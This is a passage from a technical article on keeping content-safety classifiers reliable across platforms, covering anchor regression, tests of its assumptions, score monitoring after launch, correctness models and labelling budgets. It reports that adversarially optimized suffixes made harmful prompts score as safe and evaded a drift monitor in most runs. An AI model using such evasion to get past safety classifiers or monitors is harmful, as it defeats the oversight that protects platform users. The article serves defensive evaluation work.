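2. Add posts that existing classifiers score highly, and record each post's probability of selection. If 1% of posts are harmful, 2,000 random ones contain about 20 harmful posts, and an estimated miss rate of 20% has a standard error of 9 points. With 200 harmful posts it would be about 3 points, or somewhat more after weighting.
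3. Have the same reviewers grade every post twice without seeing its source, first under one common policy and then under the policy of its own platform. Ask for a numerical severity grade as well as a yes-or-no verdict.
4. Compute embeddings with a frozen language model and reduce them to about 50 dimensions. Train on 11 platforms and test on the twelfth, for each platform in turn.
5. Compare least squares and logistic regression with their anchor versions, GroupDRO and IRM. Choose γ and all other settings using only the 11 training platforms.
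6. Set each classifier's threshold on the training platforms, then measure its miss rate and false-positive rate on the new one, along with squared error for the severity grade.

Grades under the common policy and under the local policies would separate concept shift caused by written rules from all other changes. If a method works under the common policy but fails under the local ones, the differences in the rules explain the failure. Slurs that a community has reclaimed would still need attention, because reviewers who don't know the source may misread them. A second group of reviewers, drawn from that community, could grade a sample of the posts that contain these slurs.

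Before training a classifier, researchers can test additivity by comparing the spread of the embeddings across platforms, as described earlier, and the slopes that relate embeddings to severity within each platform. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) offers a related tool that measures how much of the difference between two groups of comments can be explained by adding or removing particular words. This tool has already been useful on subgroups of Civil Comments.

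The researchers should also record how much of each new platform's shift lies in the directions in which the other 11 platforms differ. There are at most ten such directions out of 50. If the penalty helps only when most of the shift lies in those directions, that would support the explanation in Theorem 1. If it doesn't help even then, the likely causes are shifts that aren't additive or an anchor that isn't exogenous.

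The same experiment should also test whether training on more platforms works better than anchor regression. It could train the anchor model on six platforms and ordinary least squares on 11, with the same total number of labels. If least squares performs better, a company would do better to spend its effort on adding platforms to the training data than on tuning γ.

Twelve platforms are still few for detecting gains as small as the 1% to 4% seen in hospitals. If the penalty made no difference and the 12 results were independent, it would do better on ten or more platforms about 2% of the time. The results would share training data, so the true uncertainty would be larger. A convincing answer might require repeating the experiment with other platforms, or with the languages and products of a single company.

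## What can be checked before and after deployment

A company can use its training data to test many consequences of the anchor regression model, but not whether the anchor is exogenous, because a model with an exogenous anchor and one with an endogenous anchor can generate exactly the same data.

### Two causal models with identical data

In an earlier example, users' intent H influenced the leniency of their chosen site (A), the aggressiveness of their wording (X) and the severity of their posts (Y). Each of A, X and Y had variance 2, and each pair had covariance 1. In a second model, leniency comes first:

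- A = noise with variance 2
- X = A/2 + U
- Y = A/2 + V

U and V are independent of A, each has variance 1.5, and their covariance is 0.5. X then has variance 2/4 + 1.5 = 2, covariance 2/4 + 0.5 = 1 with Y, and covariance 2/2 = 1 with A. Y has the same variance as X and the same covariance with A.

If all the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, these variances and covariances determine the whole distribution. The two models therefore produce the same data, and no test on A, X and Y can distinguish them, however many posts the company collects. Anchor regression gives the same coefficients in both models, 0.5 for least squares and 0.75 for γ = 5.

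If the company relaxes the rules on every site by 2 points, wording and severity stay the same in the first model, because no arrow leaves A, but both rise by 1 in the second. The table gives the expected squared errors after the change.

| Model | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent influences leniency | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Leniency influences wording and severity | 1.75 | 1.69 |

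Least squares is the better choice in the first model and anchor regression in the second.

Any dataset, Gaussian or not, could come from a process that first draws a platform and then draws a post and label from that platform's distribution, which makes the platform exogenous. The same dataset could also come from a process in which a hidden variable determines the platform, post and label. A test can provide evidence against linear equations or additive shifts, but it can't establish exogeneity without information from outside the dataset.

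### Whether one predictor can fit every platform's average

Rothenhäusler and colleagues define a projectability condition, which they describe as testable in practice. It holds if some choice of weights b gives a mean residual of zero on every training platform. In matrix terms, appending the anchor-label covariances as a column to the anchor-feature covariance matrix must not increase its rank.

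The condition fails, for example, if two equally large platforms have the same average features but average grades 1 point apart. No weights can close that gap, so the average squared mean residual is at least 0.25 and the anchor regression criterion is at least 0.25γ. Theorem 1 still holds for any finite γ, but the worst-case error grows without limit as γ increases.

Passing the test often means little, because a text model with hundreds of features can usually bring all the mean residuals to zero. The test is more informative when platforms outnumber features, as with 12 platforms and five features. A company can then compare the smallest achievable mean residuals with what chance would produce. With 2,000 posts per platform and a residual variance of 1, chance would give a squared mean residual of about 0.0005. Much larger values suggest that platforms differ in grading or intent in ways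 the features don't reflect.

Both of the models above pass with b = 1, so the result has no bearing on exogeneity.

### Anchor stability

Anchor stability means that γ = 0 and the limit of very large γ give the same coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that every γ in between then gives them too. A company can check for anchor stability by fitting a predictor only to differences within platforms (γ = 0) and seeing whether its mean residual is zero on every platform.

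If stability, the projectability condition and the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold, then by Theorem 3 the expected squared error stays the same under shifts of any size in the training directions, and the same coefficients are the best linear predictor on every platform shifted in this way. Theorem 4 also requires a graph without cycles, an anchor that acts directly on every feature, and causal effects that don't cancel out by coincidence. Under these conditions, the coefficients are total causal effects and no hidden variable influences both features and label.

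Both theorems assume an exogenous anchor, so stability can't be evidence for one. An anchor computed from the text can be perfectly stable and still mislead. Suppose Y is the harm a writer intends, X is the wording and A is the output of a topic detector:

- Y = noise
- X = Y + noise
- A = X + noise

All noise terms are independent with variance 1. The coefficient is 0.5 for every γ, because the detector's output contains no information about Y beyond what is in the wording. The expected squared error is 0.5, but it rises to 1.5 if wording becomes rougher by 2 on a new platform for an unrelated reason. A team that assumed A was an exogenous influence on wording would have concluded from Theorem 3 that the error would stay at 0.5, and from Theorem 4 that wording affects intended harm, when in fact intended harm affects wording.

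A lack of stability is less serious, because Theorem 1 doesn't require stability. In the two-platform example, the slope fell from 2 to 1 as γ increased, and the guarantee still held.

A company could also refit the model on the same platforms a year later and compare the coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the coefficients for very large γ are the same in two datasets if projectability holds, both datasets share the matrices B and M, and their noise differs only by an overall scale factor. The shifts can have different sizes. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) presents this replicability as a form of external validity. If the coefficients have changed by more than chance would explain, something other than the size of the shifts has changed, such as the meaning of a word. If they haven't changed, users may simply have sorted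 themselves among platforms in the same way both times.

### Leaving out platforms and changing anchors

Leave-one-platform-out validation comes closest to a direct test of the guarantee. The criterion computed on the remaining platforms is an upper limit on the expected squared error for any platform in the robustness set. If the omitted platform's error is clearly above this limit, either the platform lies outside the set or one of the assumptions is wrong.

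An endogenous anchor can also pass this test. In both models from the start of this section, the expected squared error at a site 3 points more lenient than average is 1.94 with least squares and 1.73 with γ = 5, just below the limit of 1.75. γ = 5 would therefore look better in validation under both models, even though least squares is better in the first model if the company changes the rules itself.

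The value of the test also depends on how many platforms there are. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that such validation assumes future differences will resemble past ones. Even if the next platform were a random draw from the same population as five earlier ones, it would have the largest error of the six about one time in six. Choosing γ by validation had the same weakness in the hospital study, where it gave values that were too small for the most unusual hospitals.

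A company can also repeat the fit with another anchor, such as language instead of platform. If the results on omitted platforms differ a lot, they depend on which differences the penalty targets, and the company needs a reason to prefer one anchor. Similar results are weaker evidence, because several anchors can reflect the same hidden cause. In the hospital data, diagnosis codes also improved predictions, even though they were endogenous.

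### Anchors that are exogenous by design

An experiment can distinguish the two models. Suppose the company randomly assigns 100 users to rules 1 point stricter than average and 100 users to rules 1 point more lenient, then scores one post from each user. The first model predicts no difference in average wording between the groups, and the second predicts a difference of 1. The standard error of the difference is at most 0.2, so 200 users would be enough.

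A randomly assigned variable can serve as the anchor. Besides interface versions, a company could use the order in which regions receive a new feature or the team of reviewers that grades each post. The assignment must be random because if managers launch a feature first in the regions where they expect the least abuse, the launch date depends on the users. Even with random assignment, one version may drive some users away, so that the people still posting under the two versions differ in ways the experiment didn't assign.

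Theorem 1 implies that designed anchors protect only against shifts in the directions in which they move the data. Two interface versions, for example, reveal only one direction of shift. This is an inference from the theory, and no published study appears to have tested designed anchors on safety classifiers.

The shifts may also be small. If a larger text box makes messages 0.1 standard deviations longer, the two versions sit at −0.05 and 0.05 around their average. To cover a platform whose messages are one standard deviation shorter, the company needs γ = 1/0.05² = 400. The linear model would then have to hold for shifts 20 times as large as any in the experiment. Each version would also need far more than 400 posts, because the number of posts limits the effective anchor strength.

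A company can randomly assign reviewers to measure the effect of stricter grading, and randomly change the interface to measure some effects of format. It can't randomly assign people's native language or their reasons for using a product, which may be the main differences on the next platform.

### Unlabelled posts from the new platform

Once a company has unlabelled posts from the new platform, it can check part of the robustness condition. Let m be the difference between the average features on the new platform and in the training data, and let mₑ be the same difference for training platform e. Define

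S = Σ wₑ mₑ mₑᵀ

where wₑ is again the platform's share of the data. Theorem 1 implies that the new platform can be in the robustness set only if m is a combination of the mₑ and

mᵀS⁺m ≤ γ

Here S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S, which inverts S in the directions where the training platforms differ. With one feature, the left side is the squared shift divided by the average squared shift in training. If two training forums are at −1 and 1 and the new platform is at 3, the left side is 9, so γ = 5 is too small.

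With an embedding of 768 coordinates, some part of m almost always lies outside the training directions. Multiplying that part by the classifier's weights shows how far it moves the average score. A large movement means the scores depend on differences the anchor penalty did not account for. A small movement is only partly reassuring, because severity or reviewers' strictness may have changed without affecting the score, and detecting that requires labels.

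### Monitoring scores after launch

Many monitoring systems look for changes in a classifier's scores, because this requires no labels. Leong tested one such monitor on four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift: paraphrases, mixed-language text, long multi-part prompts, real jailbreaks and machine-optimized suffixes. Using 20 random seeds and two window sizes made 800 tests. In each test, the monitor received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones.

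The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 95% of the old scores and 60% of the new ones are below 0.3, the statistic is at least 0.35. Leong set the alarm threshold using streams without a shift.

In 694 of the 800 tests (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and none on a matching stream without a shift. In the other 106, it raised an alarm too early or raised one on the matching stream as well. With the smaller window, detection took 40 prompts on average. The slowest combination was Llama Guard 3 on mixed-language text, at 94 prompts.

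These results don't show how well the monitor detects lost accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered an alarm. Conversely, recall can differ greatly between platforms with identical score distributions, as an earlier table showed, and no monitor of those distributions can detect the difference.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Leong tested 22 prompts with suffixes optimized to make one classifier score them as safe, and that classifier's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Varied but harmless traffic can instead cause false alarms. When it included code, creative writing and conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

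### Why reweighted abstention often failed

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to identify uncertain prompts using conformal prediction, which gives each prompt a set of plausible labels meant to include the true label 90% of the time. The system abstained from classifying a prompt if its set contained both labels or neither.

Old calibration data no longer represent new traffic, so the system gave more weight to old examples that resembled new ones. It estimated the weights with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old embeddings from new ones, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

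For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old and new prompts perfectly. Every old example therefore got the minimum weight of 0.1, the weight for examples completely unlike the new traffic. Because the weights were all equal, the result was the same as with no reweighting. With Llama Guard 3 on paraphrases, the share of prompts whose prediction set contained the true label fell by 71.5 percentage points, and reweighting recovered only 1.5 of those points.

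Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped on the jailbreak prompts, raising this share from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong didn't measure the improvement on other kinds of shift. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test combined a change in content with an extreme change in labels.

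Even with accurate weights, reweighting can't correct for a change in the rules, because the old examples keep their old labels.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

A second model can estimate whether each of the classifier's verdicts is correct. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) designed this approach for companies whose privacy rules prevent people from reading users' prompts. The second model learns from labelled public data and takes only the prompt and the verdict as input.

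Faulkner and colleagues tested it on 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. The table shows how accurately the best version, GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples, predicted whether a verdict was correct. The baseline is to treat every verdict as correct, so its accuracy equals the guard model's own.

| Guard model | Baseline | Best correctness model | Datasets improved |
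|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

The average gains are large, but for Qwen3Guard the method beat the baseline on fewer than half of the datasets. A company can't know in advance whether its new platform will resemble the datasets where the method helped.

GPT-5.4 returned only yes-or-no judgments in this test. The other correctness models gave probabilities, but even the best had an average gap of about 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on new datasets, so a company can't average the probabilities to estimate its error rate. The probabilities were more useful for ranking verdicts. By keeping only the verdicts ranked most likely to be correct, the best models retained 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. Faulkner and colleagues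 recommend the method for ranking and abstention but advise against using it to estimate overall accuracy. The cutoffs came from labelled test data, so a company without labels might not achieve the same error rate.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use the classifier's internal activations to train two small models, one to find wrong "safe" verdicts and the other to find wrong "unsafe" ones. They then monitor how often each model predicts an error. They tested this on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding prompts and replies from a harm category the small models had not seen in training. The monitor detected all ten categories in all 100 runs, typically when the new material reached about 11.5% of traffic. In a separate experiment, updating the small models with newly labelled examples restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases without retraining the classifier.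 Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the monitor can miss a change in correctness if the monitored rates stay the same.

### How many labels a company needs

A small random sample of labels can correct biased error estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines predictions for many unlabelled examples with a few true labels, because error guarantees for fully unlabelled monitoring depend on assumptions about calibration. Suppose a correctness model predicts an error rate of 4% for all posts. In a random labelled sample, it predicts 4.5% and the true rate is 7.5%. Adding the 3-point difference to 4% gives a corrected estimate of 7% for all posts.

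Proving that a classifier meets a standard takes more labels. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many a company needs to certify, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of the decisions a system acts on are correct. If 5% are actually wrong, 179 labelled decisions give an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate. Certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 combinations of platform and language, takes 450 labelled decisions per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%, close to the 10% limit.

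The same arithmetic applies to miss rates, with harmful posts in place of decisions. Certifying a miss rate below 10% when the true rate is 5% takes 179 harmful posts. If 1% of posts are harmful, a simple random sample would need about 17,900 posts to include that many. A certificate applies only to the population sampled, so the company needs new labels after a substantial shift.

### A procedure for deployers

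The checks below are ordered from least work to most. If one fails, the company no longer has grounds to rely on Theorem 1, but the classifier may still work well. The company can then tune γ like any other setting and judge the classifier by its measured errors.

1. **Define the claim.** Write down the output, the error measure and the expected change. Theorem 1 doesn't apply if the claim concerns a miss rate, a yes-or-no label or individual users.

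2. **Trace what determines the anchor.** Ask whether users' intentions, their posts, earlier moderation or the choice of posts to label can affect it. If any of them can, don't rely on the causal guarantee. Posts that users wrote before they joined a platform can reveal self-selection.

3. **Compare the training platforms.** Estimate the spread of the features and the slopes relating them to severity within each platform. The additive model is wrong if these differ by more than chance would explain.

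4. **Check projectability and count directions.** If no predictor can bring the mean residuals close to zero, don't claim protection against arbitrarily large shifts. With only one platform, there is no protection to claim.

5. **Leave out each platform in turn.** Choose γ and all other settings without the omitted platform. Reject the guarantee if the squared error there is clearly above the limit computed from the others. If anchor regression does no better than least squares on the omitted platforms, there is little reason to use it.

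6. **Collect unlabelled posts from the new platform.** Compute mᵀS⁺m and the effect of unfamiliar directions on the average score. The guarantee doesn't cover the platform if the first number exceeds γ, and it is doubtful if the second is large.

7. **Label a random sample before enforcing decisions.** Include posts that the classifier didn't flag, and have reviewers apply the new platform's rules. A squared error clearly above the limit ends reliance on the guarantee. An unacceptable miss rate or false-positive rate should stop automatic enforcement, even if the squared error is within the limit.

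8. **Keep monitoring and labelling.** After an alarm, label recent posts to find out whether accuracy has fallen. Label a small random sample regularly even without alarms, since a change in rules or in the meaning of a word may not affect the scores. Suspend reliance on the guarantee whenever the rules, the reviewers or the way users reach the platform change, and return to step 2.
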